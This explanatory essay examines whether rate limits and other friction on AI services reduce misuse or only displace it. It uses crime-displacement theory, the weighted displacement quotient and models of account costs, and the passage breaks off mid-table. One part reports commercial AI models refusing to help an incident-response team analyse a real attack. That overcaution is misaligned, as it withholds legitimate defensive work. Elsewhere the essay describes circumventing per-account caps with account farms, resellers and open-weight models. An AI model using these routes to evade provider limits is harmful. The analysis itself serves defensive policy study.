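# Do friction and rate limits on AI agents reduce misuse or move it elsewhere?

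## What the limits are and how displacement is measured

Companies that run AI models limit how much each customer can use them, and many websites place similar limits on automated visitors. They cap requests, slow traffic, charge for access, or ask for proof of identity. These limits are partly meant to reduce misuse, meaning use that harms other people or breaks a service's rules, such as fraud, spam, intrusion or bulk copying. But abusers may go somewhere else. Criminologists have debated this problem for decades and call it displacement, which means that misuse continues in another place, at another time, by another method or against another target because of a preventive measure. The net effect matters most. It is the change in total misuse, counting both the misuse that moved and any reduction outside the places the measure covers.

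If a provider halves the weekly allowance on each account, a customer who had been using the whole allowance to send 10,000 scam messages a week can respond in three ways. The customer can pay for a second account and keep sending 10,000, send half of them through a rival service, or cut back to 5,000. In the last two cases the provider sees misuse fall by half, so it cannot tell from its own records whether the customer moved or cut back.

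Real cuts tend to be milder and to fall on everyone. On 14 September 2026, the weekly allowance in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, fell by 17%. A permanent 25% increase replaced a temporary 50% boost, so if the old standard allowance was 100, the limit fell from 150 to 125 (paddo, 2026, *The Raise That Is a Cut*).

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial that follows abusers from one AI service to another. The evidence comes from theory, trials of offline crime prevention, prices in account markets, companies' incident reports, and natural experiments. Natural experiments use before-and-after or comparison data to study a change that the researchers did not assign.

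### Rate limits and other friction

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take many steps on its own, such as browsing, writing code or calling other services. Its operator usually needs an account, because providers bill and track customers by account. The agent then reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to a service. No person has to type the requests, so an agent can send them all night.

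Friction is any payment, delay, effort or identification check that a service deliberately adds to an action. A rate limit, the most common kind, caps how many requests a service will answer in a given time. Throttling slows requests above the limit instead of refusing them.

Many services enforce a rate limit with a token bucket. For example, a bucket might hold at most 60 tokens and gain one every second. Each request uses a token, and if the bucket is empty, the request fails or waits. A program that has been idle for a minute can therefore send 60 requests at once, but after that it can send only one a second. Over an hour it can send at most 3,660 requests, using the 60 tokens in the full bucket plus the 3,600 added during the hour. The bucket's size limits bursts, while long-run use depends mainly on the refill rate.

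Anthropic uses the token bucket method, according to *Rate limits*, its technical reference for API customers. (AI companies also use "token" for the fragments of words in which they measure text.) Anthropic counts requests, input text and output text separately, and pools the traffic of a whole organisation. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation can send Claude Fable 5.2 4,000 requests a minute and get back 100,000 tokens of text. At 400 tokens per message, or roughly 300 words, that is enough for 250 scam messages a minute. A spammer working at that pace would reach the tier's $500 monthly spending cap long before the month ended, so the spending cap is a much tighter limit on this kind of misuse than the rate limit.

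Anthropic adds a ramp limit, which caps how much an organisation's usage can grow from one minute to the next, and keeps some new customers on lower limits until they build up a history. OpenAI automatically raises a customer's limits as their total purchases grow.

Other kinds of friction charge the user in a different currency:

- Delays cost time, and fees cost money.
- A CAPTCHA, a small test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, costs attention.
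- A computational puzzle makes the visitor's computer do some arithmetic before the server will answer. One visitor barely notices, while somebody fetching ten million pages pays for the processor time ten million times over.
- Phone and identity checks cost the user a number or a document, and some anonymity.
- Human confirmation makes an agent wait until a person approves a step, such as a payment, and so removes much of the advantage of running an agent unattended.

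Most rate limits apply to accounts, and an abuser can hold more than one. A per-account cap is a rate limit that the provider counts separately for each account, so ten accounts under the bucket above can send 36,600 requests in the hour. An account farm is an operation that creates or buys many accounts to get around such caps. A reseller proxy sells access to a model through accounts it controls, which hides the real user from the provider. A blocked user can also leave for a substitute, which is another service, model or method. One kind of substitute is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's limits or monitoring. The switching cost is the money, time and skill needed to move to a substitute, and whether abusers stay, move or stop depends heavily on it.

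Many limits exist mainly to save computing capacity, so they are hard to use as evidence about misuse. OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits: protection against abuse, fair access, and the load on its servers. Even its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to overload it, rather than fraud. When Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude Code in 2025, it told VentureBeat that some customers were sharing accounts and reselling access, and it told subscribers that others were running the tool around the clock and straining capacity. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code*.

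The limits have also changed with the supply of hardware. In May 2026 Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped reducing them at peak hours. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it attributed the change to new capacity, including more than 220,000 processors at a SpaceX data centre. For most models, input text that Anthropic's servers have already processed and stored does not count towards the API limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute who reuses 80% of the input can process 10 million. This exemption makes sense as a way to ration computing but not as a way to limit harm, since a scam script does the same damage whether or not the servers have already processed it.

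To prevent misuse, OpenAI suggests that developers who build products on its API cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly usage, with a hard stop or manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap.

### Forms of displacement

Criminologists usually list five forms of displacement, and some add a sixth, in which new offenders replace those who stop. Each has a fairly direct online equivalent.

| What changes | Offline | Online |
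|---|---|---|
| Place | Burglars work the next street | A spammer moves to another AI service |
| Time | Thieves wait until the patrol has gone | An operator spreads a job over the week, or runs it when the allowance refills |
| Target | Burglars turn from homes to shops | A scraper copies a smaller website that has no limits |
| Method | Burglars use the front door after the council gates the back alley | An operator splits one job across twenty accounts, or goes back to simple scripts |
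| Type of offence | Burglars turn to street robbery | A spammer takes up payment-card fraud |
| Offenders | A new dealer takes over the corner | A new reseller picks up the customers of one whose accounts the provider closed |

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, leaves out the sixth form, replacement, because the offenders whom the measure obstructed do not choose it. This distinction makes no difference to the total amount of misuse.

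Buying more accounts is hard to classify in the table because the misuse has moved if the "place" is the account, but only the method has changed if the place is the whole service. An analyst who counts incidents per account could report a drop in misuse that disappears in the total for the whole service.

Guerette calls displacement benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, and malign when it does more. If a fraudster switches from a leading model to a weak free one, the displacement is probably benign. A fraudster who moves to an open-weight model may commit fewer frauds and still leave the public worse off, if the old provider had been detecting the frauds and warning victims. Guerette therefore tells analysts to look at the severity and harm of the displaced crime as well as its volume.

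### Diffusion of benefits

A prevention measure can also reduce crime beyond the places, people, offences or times it directly covers. In 1994 the criminologists Clarke and Weisburd gave this effect its standard name, diffusion of benefits, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. Earlier researchers had repeatedly noticed it and given it different labels, including "halo effect" and "free rider effect".

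Deterrence is one of two ways Clarke and Weisburd say a measure can reduce crime beyond the places it covers. Offenders overestimate how far the risk of arrest extends. In the north of England, a bus company put live cameras on two buses in a fleet of 80 and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the children responsible did not know which buses had cameras. At the University of Surrey, incidents of theft and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after a camera went up. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that they fell just as much in the one car park the camera did not cover.

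The other way is discouragement, in which the reward no longer seems worth the effort even though the risk of arrest has not changed. On a British housing estate, burglars had been breaking in to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The estate replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglary fell across the whole estate, presumably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of coins.

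Rate limits seem less likely to produce the kind of deterrence seen with the bus cameras. That deterrence depends on offenders not knowing where the protection ends, but a customer who hits a rate limit typically gets an error message explaining it and can try a rival service within minutes. Discouragement is easier to imagine, if enough of the convenient services have limits that bulk misuse is no longer worthwhile. Clarke and Weisburd regarded diffusion as a common result of crime prevention, but they argued from a collection of examples, because researchers had only come across it by accident and nobody had yet set out to measure it.

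### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the usual measure of displacement, the weighted displacement quotient, in 2003. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied it to crime around housing projects that Milwaukee and Washington were rebuilding. The quotient needs counts of misuse from three places, before the limit takes effect (0) and after (1). A is the protected place, B is the place to which misuse may move, and C is a comparison place that the limit does not affect.

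WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C removes any trend that affects everyone. The numerator and denominator are the changes in B and A relative to that trend. When the measure works, the denominator is negative, so a positive quotient means that B improved too, which is called diffusion. A value between 0 and −1 means that some misuse moved to B, but less than the measure prevented. A value below −1 means that displacement outweighed the gain.

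Suppose a provider tightens its limits and incidents at A, its own service, fall from 1,000 to 400. Incidents at B, a rival service, rise from 500 to 800, while those at C, the comparison, stay at 1,000. As a ratio to C, B rises by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and A changes by 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. Dividing B's change by A's gives a quotient of −0.5, which means that half of the reduction at A was displaced to B. Total incidents still fall by 300.

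The result depends heavily on the comparison with C. If the counts for A and B stay the same but C rises from 1,000 to 1,200 because misuse is growing everywhere, one would expect 1,200 incidents at A and 600 at B without the limits. The limits have then prevented 800 incidents at A and displaced only 200 to B, and the quotient shrinks to −0.25. Use of every kind has grown quickly in AI services, so a before-and-after count with no comparison could mislead badly in either direction.

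Guerette works through a real case, a package of policing and prevention in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the area beside it, and rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. Guerette reports a quotient of 0.41, but these counts give 0.26. Both values indicate diffusion that was smaller than the direct effect. The total net effect was about 131 crimes prevented.

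Cahill warns that the quotient can indicate possible displacement but not its absolute size. It is also unreliable when the intervention has had little effect. If A falls only from 1,000 to 990 and B rises from 500 to 520, with C steady, the quotient is −2, which suggests severe displacement even though a count of around 500 will often change by 20 through chance alone.

The bigger problem online is choosing B. Cahill could draw rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around each housing project, since displaced crime tends not to travel far. An AI service has no surrounding area to measure. B might be any of many rival services, a reseller proxy, or an open-weight model on the abuser's own computer, where nobody counts incidents. Companies do not normally share their incident counts with one another. In the worked example, a provider that can see only A would report 600 incidents prevented, twice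 the true figure.

Adding more candidates for B does not necessarily help. Ken Pease, a British criminologist whom Clarke and Weisburd quote, pointed out that if thwarted burglars scatter into many different crimes, "even total displacement would be undetectable". If those 300 displaced incidents were spread over 30 services that each see 1,000 a month, each service would gain 10, well within normal monthly variation. Guerette gives the same warning about displacement areas that are too large for the measure under study.

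A bad choice of C can distort the results even more. Suppose the 300 displaced incidents had gone to the comparison service, so that C rises from 1,000 to 1,300 while B stays at 500. The true net effect is still a fall of 300, but the quotient is now about +0.17, which indicates diffusion, and Guerette's formula gives a total net effect of 1,050 prevented incidents. A similar AI service is the natural comparison, but it is also one of the most likely places for the abusers to have gone.

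## What theory predicts: when abusers pay, move or stop

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, examined when offenders who lose one opportunity take up another and when they stop. They assumed that offenders weigh the effort, risk and reward of particular offences, and called the opportunities, costs and benefits of each kind of crime its "choice-structuring properties". A burglar faced with new locks looks for something with similar properties, but may find nothing similar nearby. Hesseling (1994) draws on this idea in *Displacement*, a review of the empirical studies, and writes that offenders are most likely to switch when the new targets are familiar to them or have similar properties to the old ones.

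Someone who uses a hosted AI model to write 10,000 scam messages a week needs no special hardware, pays little in advance, gets fluent text in almost any language and mostly risks losing an account. A rival hosted service shares nearly all of these properties. An open-weight model on a rented computer produces similar text but takes some technical skill to set up. Writing the messages by hand shares almost none of these properties. On this account, most blocked abusers would try a rival service, fewer would download a model and hardly any would write the messages by hand, while the number who gave up would depend on prices.

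### What a request costs under a per-account cap

Suppose an abuser buys accounts and uses each one up to its weekly cap until the provider bans it. Let a be the price of an account, L the number of weeks it survives, s the weekly subscription fee and C the weekly cap. The cost of one request is then

k = (a/L + s)/C

The term a/L is the purchase price spread over the account's life. With a = $10, L = 2, s = $5 and C = 2,000, each account costs $5 a week to replace and $5 a week in fees, so 2,000 requests cost $10, or half a cent each. If the provider halves the cap to 1,000, the cost per request doubles to one cent. These figures are illustrative, as are those for the abusers below. On an API that bills by usage, the abuser also pays for the text itself.

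Banning accounts after one week instead of two would raise an abuser's cost per request from $0.005 to $0.0075. Halving the cap would raise it more, but earlier bans cost honest customers nothing unless the provider bans them by mistake. A subscriber who keeps one account for years pays only the fee, or $0.0025 per request at full use. Halving the cap would double that subscriber's cost per request too.

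The variables also affect one another. An account that sends 1,000 requests a week looks more like an ordinary customer than one that sends 2,000, so the provider may take longer to notice it. If halving the cap also stretches an account's average life from two weeks to four, the cost per request rises only to $0.0075. Stolen accounts cost even less, because the victim pays the subscription. At the same purchase price and the original cap, a request from a stolen account costs $0.0025, the same as for an honest subscriber.

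### Why cheap identities turn a cap into a price

The formula doesn't limit how many requests an abuser can make. Someone who wants 200,000 a week can buy 100 accounts, or 200 after the cut. The cap therefore works as a price as long as new identities are cheap, and *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed why it is hard to make them expensive.

Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store or process one another's data without a central server. These networks often give the same job to several machines in case one is hostile. This precaution fails if one attacker poses as several machines, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

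In Douceur's proofs, a network makes every newcomer show that it has some resource, for instance by solving a puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with 50 times that member's computing power can pass as 50 members. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create an unlimited number of identities. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because an attacker who controls as many identities as a voucher requires can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that, outside unrealistic conditions, only a trusted authority that matches identities to real entities can prevent one attacker from posing as many members.

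An AI provider runs a central service and could act as that authority, so the result does not rule out a cap per person. But most sign-up checks are weaker than the authority Douceur had in mind. A provider that accepts an email address or a phone number relies on the companies that issue them, which do not promise one per person. A phone check at sign-up also has the weakness of tests held at different times, if the same SIM card can confirm one account this month and another the next. Douceur warned designers about such borrowed mechanisms, since a seemingly unrelated change to one can undermine a system that depends on it. Checking government documents comes closer to a cap per person, but customers give up some privacy, and an abuser can still pay other people to lend their documents.

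### Three abusers and a halved cap

Now suppose a substitute costs $0.004 a request. Its relative quality, q, is the share of the abuser's usual earnings that it would bring in. If its messages fool half as many people, q is 0.5. An abuser who earns v per request makes v − k by staying with the provider, qv − $0.004 by moving, and nothing by stopping.

Suppose a link spammer, an investment scammer and a seller of fake reviews all use the provider above when it halves the cap. The link spammer earns very little per request. The investment scammer earns more and needs the better model because victims ask questions. The review seller earns as much as the investment scammer but can do almost as well with a weaker model.

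| Abuser | v | q | Profit per request from staying, before the cut | Profit from staying, after the cut | Profit from moving | Choice after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link spammer | $0.006 | 0.5 | $0.001 | −$0.004 | −$0.001 | Stops |
| Investment scammer | $0.02 | 0.5 | $0.015 | $0.010 | $0.006 | Stays and pays |
| Review seller | $0.02 | 0.9 | $0.015 | $0.010 | $0.014 | Moves |

The provider sees two of the three disappear, although only the link spammer has given up. The scammer carries on as before, but with twice as many accounts and a third less profit.

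An abuser stays as long as k is below both v and c + (1 − q)v, where c is the substitute's cost. For the scammer, c + (1 − q)v is $0.014, which k reaches when the cap falls to about 714 requests a week. For the review seller it is $0.006, so cutting the cap from 2,000 to about 1,660 would be enough to drive the seller away.

Whether abusers who leave move to a substitute or stop does not depend on how strict the limit is. They move if qv is greater than c and stop if it is smaller. A provider can choose the point at which an abuser leaves, but no limit of its own will make that abuser stop if the substitute is profitable. As substitutes improve, fewer abusers stop. With these prices, once q reaches 0.8, anyone who found the provider worth half a cent a request before the cut can also make money on the substitute, so tightening the cap stops none of them.

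Switching costs weaken the incentive to move. The review seller gains $0.004 a request by moving, so if the move takes $200 worth of time and set-up, it pays for itself after 50,000 requests, or five weeks at 10,000 requests a week. Someone who sends a few hundred a week would probably not bother, so theory predicts that large operations move more readily than small ones.

Abusers can also pay for some requests, move others and drop the rest. Suppose the investment scammer writes to the best prospects first, so that earnings fall steadily from $0.02 for the first request of the week to nothing for the 100,000th. Before the cut, the first 75,000 requests each week are profitable to send through the provider. After it, the scammer sends the best 40,000 through the provider and the next 20,000 through the substitute, and gives up on the rest. Misuse at the provider falls by 35,000 requests,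 or 47%, while total misuse falls by 15,000, or 20%. Assuming no other trend, the weighted displacement quotient from the previous section is about −0.57.

Few abusers will do this arithmetic. Most will probably rely on habit and on rumours about which service is lax. If many of them need twice as many accounts at once, the price of accounts may also rise, which would make the cut more effective than the example suggests.

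### Limits that abusers cannot see

As with the cameras on the buses, offenders cannot avoid protection when they do not know where it is. In 1998 the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt applied this idea to Lojack, a small radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car and is hidden so that nothing on the outside reveals it. A visible steering-wheel lock can send a thief to the next car, which protects the lock's owner but shifts the theft to a neighbour. Because thieves cannot tell which cars carry Lojack, they run a higher risk with every car and gain nothing by switching to the next one.

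Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in large American cities where Lojack became available, while other crime did not change noticeably. They estimated that owners who bought the device received less than a tenth of its total benefit and other people received the rest, so each owner has too little reason to buy one.

A rate limit is more like the steering lock, because providers publish their limits. Providers can hide the signs they use to decide whom to ban, and when they act on them. If a ban comes days after the request that triggered it, the abuser has trouble learning what to avoid. In the formula, hidden detection shortens L for every account that misbehaves, and buying a different account does not get around it.

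The comparison with cars is imperfect because a spammer can measure the risk more easily than a car thief can. A thief learns about it from arrests, which are rare and do the thief serious harm, whereas a spammer can buy 100 cheap accounts at each of three services and see how long they last. If only one provider uses hidden detection, the spammer will see a low average L there and can move to the service where accounts last longest. To reproduce the Lojack result, several providers would have to detect misuse about equally well, or share what they learn, so that abusers could not identify the safer services.

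### Why many weak targets go unattacked

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, doubts an idea that often underlies worries about displacement, that abusers will find whichever target is least protected. Most internet users reuse passwords, ignore warnings and put off updates, yet the paper cites estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a year. If attackers always found the weakest point, that figure should be far higher.

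Their explanation is that a bulk attacker has to make money on average over everyone attacked, including the people on whom the attack fails. The expected gain is

(1 − P) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … ) − cost of attacking everyone

where P is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway, p is the chance that a particular user falls for the attack, and G is what that user is worth to the attacker. Easy victims exist, but the attacker cannot tell who they are without paying to try everybody.

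For example, suppose someone uses their dog's name as the password to a bank account holding $100. Florêncio and Herley assume that 1% of customers do this, and that a program could discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker could then break into one account in a million. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all break into the same accounts, and each gets on average $1 per million people attacked. At half a cent per attempt, a million attempts would cost $5,000.

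So a small rise in the cost of an attempt can end a bulk attack, because v in the earlier example is averaged over a great many failed attempts. Displaced abusers also do not automatically move to every unprotected website. Many weak sites have flaws that too few others share, so nobody has written a program to exploit them. Florêncio and Herley argue that users can all be careless and still escape harm, as long as they are careless in different ways.

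This is more reassuring for potential victims than for AI companies. An attacker has to search for vulnerable victims, but a rival AI service with lax limits is useful to every abuser who signs up. Abusers should therefore find it easier to switch tools than to switch victims.

Some protection also works only because easier targets remain. Researchers found a way to defeat the PIN check on European payment cards, but criminals had little reason to use it because European shops also accepted American cards, which did not have the check. Florêncio and Herley make the same point about one-time login codes at PayPal. A determined thief could get past the codes, but has no need to while other accounts hold as much money without them. The accounts with codes would look very safe in the company's records, but if every account had them, attacking the codes might become the thieves' best remaining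 option. Likewise, good results at one AI provider with strict limits may not show what would happen if all providers adopted them.

Florêncio and Herley model only strangers who want money, which leaves out attackers driven by revenge or curiosity and those who have picked a particular person. Their model also depends on the cost of attacking, which AI may lower. lucavauda's blog post *Failure got cheap* summarises a simple model from Carlini and colleagues (2025), in which the value of an attack on a piece of software is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the code to exploit it. If a program has 1,000 users worth $10 each and the attack costs $50,000 to prepare, nobody attacks. If an AI agent cuts that cost to $2,000, the attacker makes $8,000. Thousands of little-used programs could then become worth attacking. Friction that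 makes the agent's work more expensive raises the preparation cost, which keeps some of these programs unprofitable to attack.

### Charging senders in computation

In 1992, before spam was an industry, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed using friction against bulk email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard problem for every message. They preferred this to charging money, which would discourage notes between friends.

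The sender must solve a problem that depends on the message, the destination and the time, so they cannot reuse one solution for a million recipients. The problem also has to be hard to solve and easy to check. In Dwork and Naor's example, solving takes 10 seconds of computer time and checking takes a hundredth of a second. Someone writing a letter will not notice 10 seconds, but a machine working around the clock could send only 8,640 messages a day and would need almost four months to reach a million people.

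Dwork and Naor added two exceptions. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut for solving the problem quickly, and approved bulk senders, such as conference organisers, could pay a fee to have it applied to their mail. Recipients could also keep a list of frequent correspondents whose messages need no solution.

Twelve years later, Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the problem would have to be. They considered the simple version, in which every email carries a solution, and estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. The problem had to be easy enough for a computer to send those 60 but hard enough to make spamming unprofitable.

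A machine costs up to $1 a day to buy, power and connect, and a spammer with 100 machines might want another $1 a day from each as income. At the 2004 price of about 0.005 cents per email, each machine would have to send 40,000 emails a day, which a 2.2-second puzzle for each email would be enough to prevent. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if the puzzles made spam scarce, since advertisers of products such as mortgages could afford it. At 0.1 cents each machine needs to send only 2,000 emails a day, so the puzzle must take 43.2 seconds. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times what the average honest machine sends, but the spammer would buy fast computers. Even with puzzles designed to run at similar speeds on all machines, the fastest was four times as quick as the slowest, which cuts the margin to about eight times.

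Laurie and Clayton considered it more realistic that spammers would use other people's computers. Viruses had already given them control of many machines, and owners would find it hard to notice a virus quietly solving puzzles. If spammers control a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email requires limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle must take 346 seconds. That limit is only about four times ordinary use.

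That might work if everyone sent an average amount of email. Laurie and Clayton checked one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Most sent fewer than 60 emails, but a long tail sent many more, and the two limits would have blocked 0.62% and 1.56% of customers. Counted by the hour, the scheme would have inconvenienced between 5% and 13% of legitimate senders, because spammers run their machines all day, while many people turn on the computer, send their mail and turn it off. A token bucket would ease the hourly problem by letting people save up their allowance, but it wouldn't help the heavy senders.

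Adam Back, who had independently invented a widely known puzzle scheme for email, pointed out that the calculation in an early draft ignored systems that require proof-of-work only for the first message to a stranger (Back, 2004). Laurie (2004) answered that the aim had been to test pure proof-of-work, and that other schemes might change the calculation but would bring "lots of complications". They agreed to make clearer in a revision that proof-of-work alone could not be a complete solution.

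Back's objection seems good. If only 5 of an honest user's 60 daily emails go to strangers, a limit of 250 is 50 times what the user needs instead of about four times. But a spammer who has taken over someone's computer can also use that person's address book to email every contact without solving anything. The September 2004 version of the paper concedes that hybrid schemes are possible but predicts that they would be complex and fragile.

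The same trade-off applies to a rate limit on an AI service. A uniform burden works when honest users need far fewer requests than abusers do, or can bear a much larger burden for each one. Programmers who leave an agent running all day weaken that condition, since they can send as much traffic as a spammer. Lower limits for new customers, which Anthropic uses, are closer to charging for introductions. They put most of the burden on newcomers and raise the price of an account with a long history.

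Some website owners now set computational puzzles for AI crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Here too, how well the puzzles work depends on the difference between how much computation visitors can spare and how much crawlers can.

### Whom withholding a model delays

A developer can go beyond rate limits and withhold a model's parameters. Critics say determined adversaries will get something comparable anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this argument mathematically.

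The theory involves three kinds of actor. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, can steal a model, copy its behaviour, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries have little ability to do any of this, and their number grows as access gets easier. Defenders, such as the many people who maintain software, also look for substitutes for the model, often with fewer resources than sophisticated adversaries. The developer can keep the model behind its own service, give selected defenders early access before a public release, publish the parameters with default safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

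Commey assumes that when a model is restricted, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, independently of the others. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the model raises both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. An opportunistic abuser, who had almost no chance of finding a substitute, gains nearly 100 points.

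Withholding a model therefore delays opportunistic abusers most, defenders next, and sophisticated adversaries least. If defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated adversaries do, withholding delays the adversaries more than the defenders. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, then after a year publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders, assuming the model is equally useful to both.

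None of this settles whether to publish. Commey adds up the benefits and harms over time, counting later years for less, and includes a one-time cost for the fact that nobody can recall published parameters. At the baseline values the best policy is early access for defenders, for 1.72 years, followed by public release with safeguards. Release with safeguards straight away comes a close second. Commey then varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations:

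| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came out best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted release | 6.8% |

Controlled access was the best option 2.5% of the time where opportunistic misuse was mildest and 38.2% of the time where it was most severe. It was best less often when adversaries found substitutes faster, but this speed mattered no more than the assumed benefits of openness. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best 32.3% of the time, almost as often as release with safeguards.

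The safeguards result bears most directly on friction. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can strip the safeguards from a published model at will, yet publishing with them is still usually better than publishing without them. In the baseline, Commey also assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and slow legitimate defensive work by only 13%. A barrier that is easy to evade can therefore be worthwhile if many people won't bother to evade it, but nobody has measured either percentage.

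As evidence on substitutes, Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. These results suggest a low c and a fairly high q for this kind of misuse, though the tests did not measure how long a criminal group would need to get the model working for them.

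Barriers can also push defenders towards substitutes. When an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the response team asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A small charity or a local hospital might not have the staff and hardware to do that, and would then have to go without the analysis.

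Commey lists rate limits and identity checks among the measures available to companies that sell access to hosted models, and recommends that companies record account evasion and migration to substitute services before relying on these measures. Commey says six quantities remain unmeasured, including how long sophisticated actors need to obtain a substitute and how much harm comes from people who can cause it only because access is easy.

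## Offline evidence: policing trials, vehicle security and reviews

Criminologists were measuring what blocked offenders do next long before AI services existed, and they initially assumed that offenders would commit their crimes elsewhere. Thomas Reppetto's 1976 article "Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon" discusses this problem, and later researchers cite it for the objection that police can only move crime, not reduce it. If that were right, sending extra officers to one street corner would only move drug dealers to the next.

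For years, hardly any researchers properly tested whether crime-prevention measures moved crime elsewhere. Most studied whether a measure worked in the place it covered and paid little attention to neighbouring streets. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) summarises work in Jersey City, New Jersey, that the researchers had published in full in 2006. As far as they knew, it was the first attempt to make displacement the main outcome.

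### Jersey City

The researchers chose two small areas, one with street prostitution and one with drug dealing and violence. They wanted places where displacement had a fair chance of showing up. The streets nearby had some crime, but not so much that it would hide an increase, and no physical barrier separated them from the chosen areas. The researchers also looked for crimes that bring in money, because they assumed that people who need the income would feel pressure to continue.

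For six months the police patrolled and made arrests intensively in both areas. In the prostitution area, two officers patrolled full time, undercover officers arrested large numbers of customers, and a fence went up around a wooded patch. A nine-officer narcotics team took over the drug area, which previously had two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. The researchers marked out two rings around each area, one next to it and one further out. Officers carried maps and had to justify any arrest they made in the rings, to keep the extra policing inside the target areas.

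Twelve trained observers made just over 6,000 observations before, during and after the operation, each time watching a single block for 20 minutes. In the first month, prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%, from about three incidents per observation to one, and drug activity in the other target area fell by 55%.

Prostitution in the two rings around one site fell by 63% and 55% in the first month, after an adjustment for the citywide trend. It should have risen there if offenders had simply moved round the corner. Drug activity in the rings around the other site fell by between 33% and 80%, depending on the ring and the period, but there had been so little of it that these falls were not statistically significant. Disorder there, such as loud arguments and begging, fell significantly in both rings. The comparison is weak because the researchers had no similar area without the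 extra policing, so they used emergency calls from the whole city to estimate what would have happened anyway.

They also interviewed 98 people the police had arrested in the two areas. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six people from the drug site (11.8%) said they had moved. Most lived close to where they worked. One woman said that in an area she knew, she could always find someone if she needed help. Dealers expected violence if they set up in someone else's market.

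These percentages are probably too low. The researchers found all the interviewees through arrests inside a target area, so they were unlikely to interview anyone who left promptly and stayed away.

Weisburd and colleagues give several reasons why crime also fell in the rings. Some women gave up prostitution, and offenders seem to have overestimated how far the operation extended. Arrests also took people off the streets for long periods, and some of them had probably been offending in the rings. Rate limits and account bans don't remove offenders in this way, because the owner of a restricted account can open another.

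Offenders who stayed often changed how they worked. Some women arranged meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street, and several moved their hours to very late at night or very early in the morning. Street observers could not count privately arranged meetings, so the 70% figure probably overstates the fall in prostitution itself. The researchers reply that total activity still probably fell, and that residents benefit when it leaves the street. Abusers who spread one job across twenty accounts adapt in a similar way, but the people who receive their scam messages don't benefit.

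The study originally included a burglary site, but the researchers dropped it because the police had applied the measures there inconsistently. Burglars may have been the best offline match for online fraudsters, because they do not depend on customers who know where to find them.

### What the reviews count

A larger body of evidence covers situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime so that it takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. Better locks and street lighting are examples, and a rate limit follows the same logic. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 observations on whether crime had moved (displacement) or the benefits had spread (diffusion). Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion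 in 27%.

That near tie has become the standard answer to the claim that crime always moves. It looks less comfortable when separated by type, as in the breakdown of 572 of the observations in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*:

| What might change | Observations | Displacement appeared | Diffusion appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
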